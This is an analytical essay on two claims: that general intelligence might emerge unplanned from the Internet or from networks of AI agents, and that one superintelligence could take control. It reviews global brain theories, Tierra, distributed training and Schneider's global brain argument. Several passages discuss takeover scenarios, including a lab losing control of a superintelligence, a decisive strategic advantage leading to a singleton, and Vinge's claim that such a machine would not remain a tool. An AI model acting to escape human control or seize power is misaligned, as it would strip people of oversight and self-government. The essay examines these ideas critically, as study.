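# Could intelligence arise unplanned from the Internet, and could one superintelligence take control?

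## The two claims and the terms they use

General intelligence is the ability to do the wide range of cognitive tasks that people do, and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system with that ability. A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms people in virtually all cognitive domains. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind observe in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that safety researchers have mostly pictured the first AGI as a single system that one institution develops and can therefore test before release.

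The Internet claim is that general intelligence could arise from networked computers without anyone building it. The takeover claim is that a single superintelligence could outgrow every rival and take control of the world.

Either claim can be true without the other, because the Internet claim is about how a mind originates and the takeover claim is about who ends up in control. Science fiction often combines them in an Internet that wakes up and seizes power. But a mind spread across the network might have no central point of decision and might rule nobody. A takeover also doesn't require an Internet mind, since one laboratory could build a superintelligence on purpose and then lose control of it, or use it to dominate everyone else. Both claims could also be false, if several laboratories build AGI deliberately and remain rivals.

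### A short history

The idea of a planetary brain is older than the electronic computer. *World Brain* (Wells, 1938) collects lectures and essays from 1936 to 1938 in which the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a permanent World Encyclopaedia. Its editors would correspond constantly with every university and research institution, sorting and summarising their findings, and any student with a projector could read copies on microfilm. Wells had a political aim. He thought that the knowledge needed to solve the problems of the 1930s already existed but was powerless against dictators because it was scattered. In his scheme, people would do all the thinking, and the machinery would only store and copy their work.

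The French palaeontologist and Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin gave the idea a spiritual interpretation. He described a "noosphere", a global network of thought and communication, and expected it to end in a kind of super-consciousness. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen traces this history and presents the modern form of the hypothesis, that people, computers and the links between them form one distributed intelligence, the global brain.

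The takeover claim has a separate origin in the work of the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He expected people to build the first such machine, probably out of vast artificial neural circuitry, and ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. He also thought it more likely than not that the first would be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

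Peter Russell, a British writer trained in physics, psychology and computer science, popularised the phrase "global brain" in a 1982 book published in Britain as *The Awakening Earth*. An updated chapter from it, *Towards a Global Brain*, compares humanity's development to that of the fetal brain. Nerve cells in the fetal brain multiply very rapidly for about five weeks, and then the brain grows mainly by forming new connections between them. Russell argues that humanity has likewise completed most of its population growth and that people have begun to connect with one another.

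In that picture, people were the nerve cells and computers carried their messages. Mayer-Kress and Barczys (1995), in *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network*, treated the computers as active processors also, working alongside people, so the basic unit became a user together with a workstation. Heylighen and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel founded a discussion group on the subject soon afterwards, and Goertzel forecast that the Net would become a largely autonomous intelligent system within a decade or two.

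The current version also replaces the people with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools and acting on their surroundings. Developers now connect agents through shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, which let an agent find tools or pass work to another agent. Tomašev and colleagues argue that general capability may appear first in a network of complementary agents, none of which is an AGI, and they call this patchwork AGI. They cite as a precedent engineer Eric Drexler's 2019 argument that superintelligent capabilities would more likely come from many narrow AI services working together than from one all-purpose agent. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) restates the hypothesis, placing the general capability in the network of interactions rather than in any individual node.

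### Planned or unplanned, one system or many

Emergence occurs when a whole system gains a capacity that none of its parts has alone. Engineers can produce it on purpose. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a group of agents set up to write a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent gathers news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the trend analysis, and a coordinating agent assigns the work and assembles the result.

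The Internet claim requires the stronger notion of unplanned emergence, meaning emergence that was not the aim of any designer, training process or organisation. By this definition, a language model's skills count as planned. Nobody writes them by hand, and some surprise the model's developers, but the developers trained it for broad competence.

A separate question is whether the result is one system or many. It is more useful to count centres of decision than machines, since a single system can run on thousands of machines. In *Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) gives an example of the least familiar combination. He lists several routes to superhuman intelligence, including the possibility that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent entities. He lists this separately from the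 deliberate development of an intelligent computer.

| | One system | Many systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Planned** | Good's ultraintelligent machine, which people build and which then designs its successors | Wells's World Brain, an organised network of institutions sharing one body of knowledge |
| **Unplanned** | Vinge's computer network that "wakes up" as a single entity | A patchwork AGI that forms among agents that different companies released for their own purposes |

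The division between the columns is not sharp. Wells wanted his encyclopaedia to "centralise mentally but perhaps not physically", which puts it close to the left-hand column. Patchwork AGI can also be planned, if a developer assembles the agents to achieve general capability. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about the spontaneous kind, because it might go unrecognised, while a developer who intends the result at least has the chance to build in safeguards.

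The grid also shows how little the two claims overlap. The Internet claim is about the bottom row. The takeover claim is that events end in the left-hand column with no rival left, whichever cell they started from. A system can be in that column for years without taking control.

### Intelligence, agency and consciousness

Talk of the Internet "waking up" conflates intelligence, agency, and consciousness. Intelligence here means competence at cognitive tasks. Agency is pursuing goals through action. Consciousness is subjective experience, meaning there is something it is like to be the system.

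An article in *Times Higher Education* by the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski, written when the Internet was by his count 37 years old, shows how easily a discussion can move from capability to agency to consciousness. He begins by noting that the network holds a vast amount of information, which search engines retrieve almost instantly. He then asks whether the Internet, which answers only the questions people think to ask, might one day ask its own, which is a question about agency. By the end he is asking whether the Internet might already be aware of itself. He doesn't connect the three ideas. A search engine can answer many questions without having goals, and a computer worm can spread across thousands of machines with almost no intelligence. Sejnowski concedes that nobody knows whether some animals are conscious in the way people are, so there is no accepted test to apply to a network.

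In his own summary of *The Global Brain* (2006), Russell describes the Internet linking humanity into one community and a spiritual awakening turning that community into a "collective consciousness". The linking is documented, but the awakening is a hope about people's values, and expanding the network would not bring it about.

The Internet claim requires intelligence, and the takeover claim also requires either agency or a human owner who supplies the goals. Neither claim requires consciousness, and evidence about a system's capabilities cannot settle whether it is conscious.

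### Three versions of the Internet claim

People who say that the Internet might become intelligent disagree about what "the Internet" includes.

On the narrowest reading, the Internet's hardware, protocols and ordinary software become intelligent without help from human users. Sejnowski comes closest to this when he compares the Internet's storage and communication capacity with those of the cerebral cortex, and its routing of data packets with the way signals pass through hubs in the brain. The comparison concerns raw capacity, which doesn't imply competence, since a warehouse of encyclopaedias also holds more information than a reader can. He also thinks search engines made the network "come alive", but companies designed them to do what they do, so they are a poor example of unplanned intelligence.

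On a broader reading, people and machines together form one distributed intelligence, which is what Heylighen, Russell, and Mayer-Kress and Barczys mean by the global brain. This claim can be almost trivially true. Mayer-Kress and Barczys require only that the collective process information at a higher level than individuals can attain. Any large library or research institute does that, and so does Wikipedia, whose volunteers had written more than three million English articles by 2010. Yet Heylighen, who admires Wikipedia as a collective memory, considers it far from an active and autonomous global brain. Anyone making a more interesting version of the claim therefore has to explain what the whole does beyond what its human members already do through it, and whether it could set its own direction.

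In the newest reading, the parts no longer have to be simple and can be many capable AI agents, each deliberately trained, that jointly reach general capability. Most of the intelligence is then planned, and only the combination might be unplanned. This makes the claim much easier to believe than the cables-only version, but also less startling. People may still take part. Tomašev and colleagues accept that human involvement could make the idea trivial, but they still count the network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hire people only for narrow or physical jobs.

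All three versions need an explanation of how the whole system would get better at anything. This is the problem of credit assignment: working out which parts of a system contributed to a result, so that those parts can be changed. When a company trains a neural network, an algorithm does this for every connection. In a market it happens crudely, as some suppliers profit and others go bankrupt. Linking computers together does not by itself provide a way to do this.

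### The vocabulary of the takeover claim

The takeover claim is a chain of steps. Good described recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the research that produces better AI, which then improves that research further. If this works, it leads to a takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Writers call a takeoff fast or slow depending on how long it takes. The length matters because a slow takeoff gives competitors time to copy, buy or steal what the leader has.

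A leader has a decisive strategic advantage when it is far enough ahead to dominate the world against all opposition. It may not use that advantage, but if it does and succeeds, the result is a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level with no effective rival. A singleton could be an AI or, for example, a sufficiently strong world government. A world is unipolar if one system or actor holds decisive power, and multipolar if several do.

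These terms leave open whether the ruler would be a superintelligence pursuing its own goals or a company or state whose superintelligence obeys it. Good forecast that the machine would be humanity's last necessary invention, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quotes this passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and replies that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Both men accept the intelligence explosion but disagree about control. Someone who doubts the explosion can reject the takeover claim without taking a side in that disagreement.

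### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Theory can show what would have to happen for either claim to come true and reveal a missing step, but it cannot show that the step ever occurs.

The most direct test of the "unplanned" part of the Internet claim comes from experiments in which programs copy themselves, vary and compete with no target set by a designer. These run in small artificial worlds, so a positive result shows that such a process exists but not how far it could go. Experiments with groups of AI agents test whether a group outperforms its best member, ideally with the same amount of computing. Because researchers assemble the groups, success is evidence for emergence but provides little evidence about whether it could happen unplanned. Observations of live systems can help here, because one well-documented case is enough to prove that programs can coordinate in ways nobody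 intended, though coordination on one task is far from general intelligence. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a suitable bar for general intelligence, which is that the network routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, across a broad enough range of cognitive domains to count as general. They add that a network might cross this bar gradually, with no clear moment of arrival.

Nobody can run an experiment on the takeover claim as a whole, so the evidence is more indirect. Growth models show how a lead would widen or shrink under stated assumptions, and they are only as reliable as those assumptions. Figures on who owns the chips and the leading AI models, and who earns the revenue, show how close the field is to having a single leader now, but not what would happen once AI was doing most of the research.

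The takeover claim often comes with the statement that most AI researchers discount the centralised scenario. Surveys are the right evidence for that statement, because it is about what researchers believe. Surveys can't establish whether a single system will take control, because the researchers could be wrong.

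## Theories of an Internet mind, and the objections

### A web that learns from its readers

In the mid-1990s, most writers on an Internet mind reasoned that web pages link to one another somewhat as neurons do, so a large enough web might think. Heylighen complained in Heise's *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain* that none of the proposals he had read clearly explained how the network would learn, think, solve problems or discover new concepts. He and his colleague Johan Bollen, at the Free University of Brussels, tried to supply a mechanism, starting with learning.

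They took it from the brain. Hebb's rule, which the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, holds that the connection between two neurons strengthens when they are active in close succession. Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, applied the same idea to links between pages. A link that many readers follow grows stronger, and a link that few follow falls behind. In a companion paper, Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, turned this into three rules with numbers:

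- **Use:** when a reader moves from page A to page B, the link from A to B gains 1.
- **Transitivity:** when a reader moves from A to B and then to C, the link from A to C gains 0.5.
- **Symmetry:** when a reader moves from A to B, the link from B back to A gains 0.3.

The use rule can only strengthen links that readers already see. Transitivity and symmetry introduce new ones, which later readers follow or ignore. Bollen and Heylighen chose the values 0.5 and 0.3 to balance new links against proven ones, but admit that the values are largely arbitrary.

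In a simple example, there are three pages, on bread, yeast and beer, and all six possible links between them start at 0.1. Ten readers go from bread to yeast and then to beer. Six later readers notice that the bread page now has a link to beer and go there directly.

| Link | Start | After 1 reader | After 10 readers | After 6 more go straight from bread to beer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread → yeast | 0.1 | 1.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
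| Yeast → beer | 0.1 | 1.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Bread → beer | 0.1 | 0.6 | 5.1 | 11.1 |
| Yeast → bread | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Beer → yeast | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Beer → bread | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The shortcut from bread to beer reached a strength of 5.1 before anyone clicked it, and it ended as the strongest link on the bread page although no editor put it there. The same rules can also strengthen useless links. In Bollen and Heylighen's example, a reader who goes from "cat" to "mouse" to "cheese" strengthens a link from "cat" to "cheese". The rules never reduce a link's strength, so a bad link falls in the ranking only when readers ignore it and other links on the page gain strength.

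They made a page for each of the 150 most frequent nouns in a standard collection of English texts and gave the links between the pages small random strengths. A visitor saw one word with the ten words most strongly linked to it, picked the best association, and landed on that word's page. They ran the experiment twice, three months apart, with more than 600 volunteers each time. Visitors made an average of about ten choices before leaving.

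The network organised itself quickly. The word "mind" began with links to "table", "order", "figure" and "party". After visitors had made 4,200 choices across the whole network, the top links from "mind" were "thought", "idea", "knowledge" and "view". In the second run, the transitivity and symmetry rules introduced at least 6 of the 20 strongest links before visitors began to reinforce them.

In the first run, which lacked the symmetry rule, almost every path ended in one cluster of heavily linked words, and words outside the cluster had too few visitors to acquire good links. Adding the rule in the second run eased this problem by creating links back out of the cluster. Bollen and Heylighen then found nine clusters of related words and judged that nearly every word was in the right one. That judgment seems generous, since the cluster they named "Intimacy" contained "love", "family" and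 "friend" but also "church", "figure" and "music". The clusters from the two runs overlapped by 76%, which suggests that the random starting values mattered little, though Bollen and Heylighen caution that two runs are not an adequate sample.

The network had learned which words English speakers associate with each other. No visitor wrote that map down, so it emerged in a modest sense, but the emergence was planned, because the researchers designed the rules to produce it. The experiment didn't test whether the network could answer a question or pursue a goal. Bollen and Heylighen acknowledged that the Web of 1996 "evolves, but does not adapt". A brain acts on what it knows, perceives the effects and corrects its knowledge, and the Web had no such loop.

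Applying the rules to the whole Web would have required changes to its basic protocol, because a server would need to identify the page a reader had visited two steps earlier. The rules also needed a check on quality, since a promising link can lead to a useless page. Bollen and Heylighen suggested counting a click only if the reader then stayed for a while. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Learning Webs* describes a later version in which a link strengthens in proportion to readers' interest in the pages at both ends. The scheme never became part of the Web's protocols. The nearest equivalents are search rankings and recommendation systems, which companies built inside their own services and trained for their own purposes.

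Learning was meant to be the first of several stages, followed by "thinking". A query would activate some pages, and the activation would spread along the links in proportion to their strength and collect on pages that several routes lead to. Heylighen and Bollen imagine an owner whose dog keeps licking the mirror. A keyword search fails if no document contains all of the words "dog", "licking" and "mirror". Spreading activation would get from "dog" to "animal", from "licking" to "touching" and from "mirror" to "glass", and find a document about animals that like to touch glass. Small programs would carry the search from server to server, copying themselves wherever the path forked, with a cut-off to keep them from multiplying like viruses.

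In the final stage, the Web would form its own concepts and rules. It might find that most dogs recorded as licking mirrors also had a particular nervous disease, and infer that mirror-licking is a symptom, even if no document mentions this. Heylighen and Bollen list techniques that might do this, including statistical analysis and genetic algorithms, but concede that these had not yet been integrated. They had a tested mechanism for organising links and a sketch of one for finding documents, but only a list of possible techniques for discovering anything new, the task that would most need general intelligence.

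### Goertzel's plan to build one

Ben Goertzel proposed to design the intelligence and use the Internet to house it. Heise reports that Goertzel's 1996 "WorldWideBrain" was to be a massively parallel intelligence that would emerge from a worldwide community of already intelligent Web agents. Goertzel expected more intelligent agents to produce a more intelligent whole.

He imagined an AI system running across tens of thousands of company networks and absorbing the way people at work ask and answer questions. At first it would be separate from its users, who would deal with it through a screen or headset. Later people would merge with it, perhaps through implants, or by doing so much online that their habits became part of its memory. His company, IntelliGenesis, was developing software called Webmind that he hoped would start the process. The company ran out of money in 2001.

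A start-up can fail for many reasons, so the closure is weak evidence against the idea. However, the plan depended on agents that were already intelligent, which nobody could build in the 1990s. Goertzel was also aiming at a general intelligence, so if he had succeeded, the emergence would have been planned and the Internet would have hosted a deliberately engineered AI.

### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

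Developers have since produced much more capable programs, and the philosopher Susan Schneider has made large language models, or LLMs, the basis of a newer argument. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues roughly as follows:

1. AI keeps improving until at least one system is "hyperintelligent".
2. At least one hyperintelligent system is a global brain, with an integrated worldwide presence on the Internet that includes the leading apps and search engines or works with them.
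3. People connect to it as nodes that both send it information and receive feedback from it.
4. If all of this happens, the connected people are part of a global brain.

She concludes that connected people become part of a global brain.

Schneider thinks hyperintelligence is already here, because her term includes savant systems as well as superintelligence. Savant systems, as she calls them, far exceed people in some respects and fall well short in others. An LLM, for example, can draft ten pages in seconds and draw on a large part of the Internet, but it invents facts and tends to agree with its user. She thinks such a system might never match the human profile of abilities, since no developer would weaken its strengths to do so, and that it might reach superintelligence without passing through human-like AGI. This is a reasonable point about how AI develops, but counting savant systems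 as hyperintelligent makes the premise about hyperintelligence much easier to satisfy than it sounds.

She also considers the premise about nodes true today, because a phone makes someone a node, as a brain implant would. A beach camera only sends data, whereas a social media user sends data and receives a feed chosen in response, which affects what the user does next. Her evidence about existing platforms establishes a feedback loop between people and algorithms, but it doesn't show that the loop belongs to anything like a brain.

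Most of the argument therefore depends on the claim that some system is a global brain. Schneider's definition requires a hyperintelligent system that draws on a large amount of Internet content, has many of the brain's capacities, such as memory, attention and prediction, and includes nodes such as data centres, sensors and people. It must also be a complex adaptive system, meaning that its parts adjust to one another and to their surroundings without complete central direction, as in an economy. Finally, it must be, in Schneider's terms, either "autonomous", meaning that it sets and pursues its own goals, or "leashed in", meaning that an organisation controls it.

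That last condition matters a great deal to the Internet claim. Her example of a global brain in the making is Alphabet, which links Gmail, search, maps, translation and its other services through shared AI models and databases. She says centralised goals and decisions guide this kind of integration. If it grew into a leashed global brain, the result would be a very large, planned product. An autonomous global brain would fit the Internet claim better, but her evidence for one is thinner. She cites an OpenAI experiment in which AI teams playing hide-and-seek learned to stockpile objects. Their strategies surprised the researchers, but the researchers had trained them with rewards for hiding and finding, and an unplanned Internet mind would have to get such a learning signal from somewhere else.

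Schneider finished the article in January 2025 and expects a global brain within five to ten years, or by about 2030 to 2035. She thinks nobody can be sure whether one exists already, partly because governments may run secret systems that draw on the public ones, and partly because an app can belong to several networks at once, so even specialists can't tell where one network ends and another begins. These are fair reasons for uncertainty, but they also make her claim hard to test, because someone who finds no global brain can always suppose that it is hidden or that they drew the boundaries in the wrong place.

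Schneider's practical worry, which she calls the megasystem control problem, doesn't depend on the outcome. A megasystem is a set of interconnected AI services. Each company tests and adjusts its own products, but when those products interact across the Internet, together they can behave in ways that aren't obvious from how each behaves alone. No company or government has the authority to correct this combined behaviour. Schneider compares the companies' safety work to studying a single bird to explain a flock. Services might form alliances or factions, and separately designed safeguards might work against one another.

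Programs well below general intelligence can together cause harm that none of their owners intended, just as a traffic jam can form without anyone wanting one. Schneider's argument therefore supports the possibility of unplanned behaviour more than that of an unplanned mind. The intelligence in her account comes from LLMs that companies trained on purpose, as it does in the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

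### Bostrom on an Internet that "wakes up"

In the popular version of the Internet claim, the network wakes up once it is large and complex enough, without any trained models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers this possibility in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he thinks a large system of connected people could become superintelligent through better communication, incentives and ways of pooling what its members know, and he treats the Internet as a candidate. He then asks whether the Internet could become something like a single, unified intellect rather than a loose collective.

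Bostrom himself notes that skilled engineers have found machine intelligence extremely hard to build, so it is difficult to believe that it would appear spontaneously. He finds it more plausible that the Internet would become intelligent through many people's work over many years than by accident. They would improve its search algorithms, data formats, software agents and the protocols those agents use to interact, until the network lacked only one ingredient for explosive growth. When somebody added this "final missing constituent", the system might rapidly become superintelligent. Bostrom observes that this route converges with the development of artificial general intelligence, which he discusses earlier.

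The engineering objection is weaker now than it was in 2014. Developers have since found that fairly simple training procedures, given enough data and computing power, produce many abilities that nobody programmed individually. So intelligence may need less detailed design than people once thought, but it still needs a training procedure, data and a reason to run the training.

Whether Bostrom's scenario counts as unplanned depends on the missing constituent. If it is a general learning algorithm, somebody wrote it and presumably knew what it was for. It could also be a minor change that an engineer made to how agents share their results, in order to cut costs. In that case the last step would be unplanned, although nearly all the work before it was deliberate. Bostrom leaves both possibilities open. He offers no mechanism by which cables, routers and web pages would become intelligent without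 deliberate work, and he in effect abandons that version in his reply to the engineering objection.

### Why connecting computers does not teach them

An Internet router reads a packet's destination address, looks up the next stop in a table, sends the packet on and keeps no memory of its contents. The network does use feedback. Routers exchange information about which routes are working, and a computer sends more slowly when its packets go missing. But all of this feedback concerns delivery. If a packet contains part of a wrong answer to a chemistry question, the router receives no signal that the answer is wrong, and it has no setting that would make the next answer better. Such feedback can therefore improve delivery indefinitely without making the Internet any better at chemistry.

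Training a neural network works differently, and a network with four connections is enough to show how. Feed it the number 1. One internal unit multiplies the number by 0.5, and another multiplies it by 0.2. The output unit then multiplies the first result by 0.8 and the second by −0.5 and adds them:

output = (0.8 × 0.5) + (−0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3

Suppose the correct output is 1, so the network's answer is 0.7 too low. The training algorithm, backpropagation, calculates for each connection how fast the output would rise if that connection's weight increased slightly. It multiplies this rate by the error and by a step size, here 0.5, and adds the result to the weight.

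| Connection | Old weight | Sensitivity of the output | Change (0.5 × 0.7 × sensitivity) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first unit | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.28 | 0.78 |
| Input to second unit | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.175 | 0.025 |
| First unit to output | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.175 | 0.975 |
| Second unit to output | −0.5 | 0.2 | +0.07 | −0.43 |

With the new weights, the output is (0.975 × 0.78) + (−0.43 × 0.025), or about 0.75. One correction has reduced the error from 0.7 to 0.25.

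The weights leading into the two units moved in opposite directions. Both units were active, but one pushed the answer up and the other pulled it down. Adjusting weights according to their effect on the answer is called credit assignment. A rule that strengthened every connection in use would have increased both weights. The learning web has this limitation, because it strengthens the links that readers follow without an independent measure of whether they led to a right answer.

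The procedure also needed a correct answer to compare each prediction with, and nothing in the routing system provides one. When developers train a language model, they have it predict the next word in a passage of text, and the actual next word is the correct answer. They repeat this across an enormous quantity of writing on all kinds of subjects, so the error signal covers a very wide range of knowledge.

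This objection has limits. Neuroscientists doubt that brains use backpropagation in this form, and many synapses appear to change by local rules similar to Hebb's. But pleasure, pain and surprise influence those changes, and natural selection shaped the brain. The Internet's routing system has no suitable signal, but one could arise in the software that runs on the Internet's computers.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch has also compared the Internet with the brain, in discussing whether it is conscious. He defends integrated information theory, which holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another to form an irreducible whole. In a 2013 interview with *Wired*, he estimated that the Internet had about 10<sup>19</sup> transistors, some ten thousand times the number of synapses in a human brain, and said that on his view it feels like something to be the Internet.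 He also warned that the comparison depends on how integrated the network is, since computers exchanging packets connect only briefly, whereas neurons stay connected. Nobody has calculated the theory's measure for a system near that size, and many consciousness researchers reject the theory. Koch argued in *The Feeling of Life Itself* (2019) that conventional digital computers have almost no consciousness, whatever software they run. Schneider mentions the theory only as a possible way to measure how tightly AI services are connected, and does not claim that a global brain would be conscious.

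### The people behind the web

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thinks people who see a mind in the Internet are mistaking other people's work for one. In his essay *Digital Maoism* (2006), he argued that the network's value lies in the people it connects, and that treating it as an entity with its own opinions devalues them. Individual volunteers wrote Wikipedia's articles, for example, though the site reads as if it had a single impersonal author. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), he made the same point about automatic translation, which can look like machine understanding but relies on vast numbers of translations by people whom nobody credits or pays.

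The learning web fits Lanier's description well. Its associations between "mind" and "thought" came from about 1,200 visitors, and it would stop changing without more of them. Heylighen and Bollen would not have minded, since they wanted the web to absorb its users' knowledge. Lanier's objection is stronger against the claim that the machines are becoming intelligent on their own. Before crediting the network with an ability, one should ask how much of its performance would remain if people stopped contributing.

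With current AI models, a good deal would survive. A trained model keeps working after its developers stop collecting text, and it can apply what it learned to problems that were not in that text. People also learn most of what they know from others, and that doesn't make their competence an illusion. Some systems rely even less on human examples. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself rather than copying human games, though its developers supplied the rules and the goal of winning. Lanier is right that people routinely overlook the human contribution to the web, but this doesn't show that machines trained on it have no abilities of their own.

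### Evolution, markets and search engines

The strongest reply to the engineering objection is that intelligence does not strictly require a designer, since blind evolution has produced human-level general intelligence at least once. Bostrom makes this point to argue that programmers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much more efficiently. Supporters of the idea that intelligence could arise unplanned from the Internet can use the same point to argue that programmers might not be needed.

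Evolution has a form of credit assignment, though. Organisms copy themselves with small variations, and variants that are better at surviving and reproducing leave more copies. The signal is crude and slow, but it reaches every inherited trait that affects reproduction, and it has operated on Earth for more than three billion years. The Internet as a whole has no offspring and doesn't compete with other Internets. Schneider thinks a global brain is likely, but she says it would be shaped by market forces, the cost and speed of computing, and regulation, not by a Darwinian process. Programs that copy themselves, as in experiments on digital evolution, are a better candidate for evolving this way.

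Evolution shows that intelligence can arise without design, but its success on Earth does not show how often such a process succeeds. Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence arose, so they would find at least one success in their own past even if evolution almost never produced intelligence.

Scientific American's *Is AI Dangerous?* is more sympathetic to the idea that the Internet could become intelligent. It suggests that intelligence might evolve in very complex systems of the right sort, though nobody knows exactly which conditions it needs. People may already be creating those conditions by placing machine learning among the Internet's data, apps, traffic-control algorithms and sensors. Not knowing the conditions is a fair reason to avoid calling the idea impossible, but it doesn't show that they have been met. Many complex systems, such as weather and river deltas, show no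 sign of intelligence.

A more concrete reply is that some systems on the Internet already adapt. Search engines adjust their rankings according to what people click, and advertising systems learn which messages sell. Like markets, these systems assign credit to what works, and unlike routers, they respond to the content of the information they handle. But most of their objectives are narrow. A recommendation system can become extremely good at keeping people watching without learning unrelated skills, such as how to repair an engine.

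Profit is a broader signal, because customers will pay for almost any useful cognitive work, including translation, diagnosis, programming and legal research. A market that rewards all of these in a sense rewards general intelligence, though nobody decided that it should, and this makes profit the most plausible source of a general learning signal on today's Internet. But the market mostly responds by funding companies that train general AI models on purpose, which fits Bostrom's conclusion that this route merges with ordinary AI development. For general intelligence to arise unplanned, profit would have to select among combinations of agents whose owners each wanted something narrower. The theory doesn't rule this out, but it remains only a possibility until someone observes it.

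### What networked hardware can do with an objective

Hardware is not the obstacle to an Internet mind. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, an early paper by Bostrom, describes a project intended to get ten trillion operations per second from a hundred thousand volunteers' computers, or about a hundred million from each. Volunteers would install a screen saver that received tasks from a central computer. According to the paper, this works best for jobs that divide easily, such as trying every possible key to a code. Bostrom thought that, with faster connections, huge brain simulations might one day run the same way.

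Training a neural network is harder to divide than code-breaking, because the machines have to keep combining their corrections. Inside a data centre, they may do so after every step over very fast links, but over the ordinary Internet they would spend most of their time waiting. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups exchange and average what they have learned.

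Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters, which it released in November 2024. According to the company's technical report, it trained the model on a trillion tokens, or word fragments, using computing power from 30 independent providers across three continents. Up to 14 groups of machines were active at once, and providers could join or leave during training. The groups exchanged updates only every hundred steps and compressed each number from 32 bits to 8, which together reduced the traffic 400-fold.

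INTELLECT-2 followed in May 2025, with 32 billion parameters. Prime Intellect started from an open model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Volunteers' machines ran the model on mathematics and programming problems, software checked the answers, and a central set of machines updated the model and sent the new version to the volunteers. Prime Intellect reported only a slight improvement over the original, which Alibaba had already trained heavily with reinforcement learning.

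These projects show that computers scattered across the Internet can jointly train a capable model. But people had to provide the architecture, the training data, the objective, the method for combining updates and the checks on volunteers' work. The same hardware and connections had existed for some time without producing a language model by themselves. Prime Intellect made its larger INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, by taking another company's open model and training it further on 512 Nvidia H200 chips in 64 closely connected machines.

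## Experiments in which programs evolve without a designer

Evolution needs copying, copying errors, and competition between the variants, all of which a computer can supply. In the 1950s the mathematician Nils Barricelli ran populations of numbers that copied themselves under simple rules. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) traces current experiments with random code back to his work. The experiments differ mainly in how much the researcher provides at the start.

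### Tierra

Thomas Ray, a tropical ecologist at the University of Delaware, built a system called Tierra around 1990. According to *Tierra*, a Stanford University course page, his reason was that evolution is the only process proven to produce intelligence. Ray wrote a single self-copying program, 80 instructions long, and put it in a block of memory with room for several hundred such programs.

This "ancestor" located its own beginning and end, reserved a free stretch of memory, copied itself there one instruction at a time, and released the copy as a separate program with its own processor time. Then it reserved another stretch and made another copy. According to Ray (1995), 48 of the 80 instructions did nothing when executed. They served in groups of four as markers that the program used to locate parts of its own code.

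Tierra flipped bits at random, so some copies differed from their parents. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted the oldest programs, and it deleted a program sooner if its instructions kept failing. Ray set the programs no task. A lineage became common by copying itself quickly and avoiding deletion.

Shorter programs take less time to copy, so many lineages shrank. The University of Delaware's Messenger reported in 1992 that the smallest self-copying program had 22 instructions and copied itself almost six times faster than the ancestor. Parasites also appeared that had lost their copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. They could do this because Tierra let programs execute, but not overwrite, each other's code. Some hosts then became immune, and "hyper-parasites" used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves. Ray also found programs that could reproduce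 only in groups, and cheats that exploited them.

All of these novelties came from one ancestor, and Ray had designed none of them. But each was a way of getting copied, and Ray later judged that the original Tierra had produced only modest increases in complexity.

### Tierra on the Internet

Ray thought evolution might go further in a larger and more varied world. In 1994, the California Academy of Sciences reported his estimate that a single machine complex enough for this would cost $300 million. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995), he suggested building the world from many people's computers instead. Ray wrote in *Network Tierra FAQ* that he hoped to set off a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the period over 500 million years ago when most of the major animal groups first appear in the fossil record.

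The new ancestor was the digital equivalent of a many-celled animal, with several processes, or threads, running different parts of its code at once. In *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms*, Ray and Hart (1999) describe a mature form with ten threads, two for reproduction and eight for sensing conditions on the network. Ray explains in *Evolution of Complexity* (2000) that he chose this design because he believed the richest evolution on Earth followed the step from single cells to bodies with specialised cells.

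*Network Tierra* (Ray 1998) reports tests on about 150 machines in Japan, the United States and Europe. On a single machine, small programs that only copied themselves locally would have outcompeted the others again. Ray therefore added an "apocalypse", which killed every program on a machine at random intervals, so only lineages that had spread to other machines survived. Tierra also paused for ten minutes whenever the machine's owner touched the keyboard or mouse, which favored programs that could find idle computers.

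Network Tierra did not produce a digital Cambrian explosion. It favored programs that could move around the network and find processor time, and none of them is known to have developed a general ability to solve problems.

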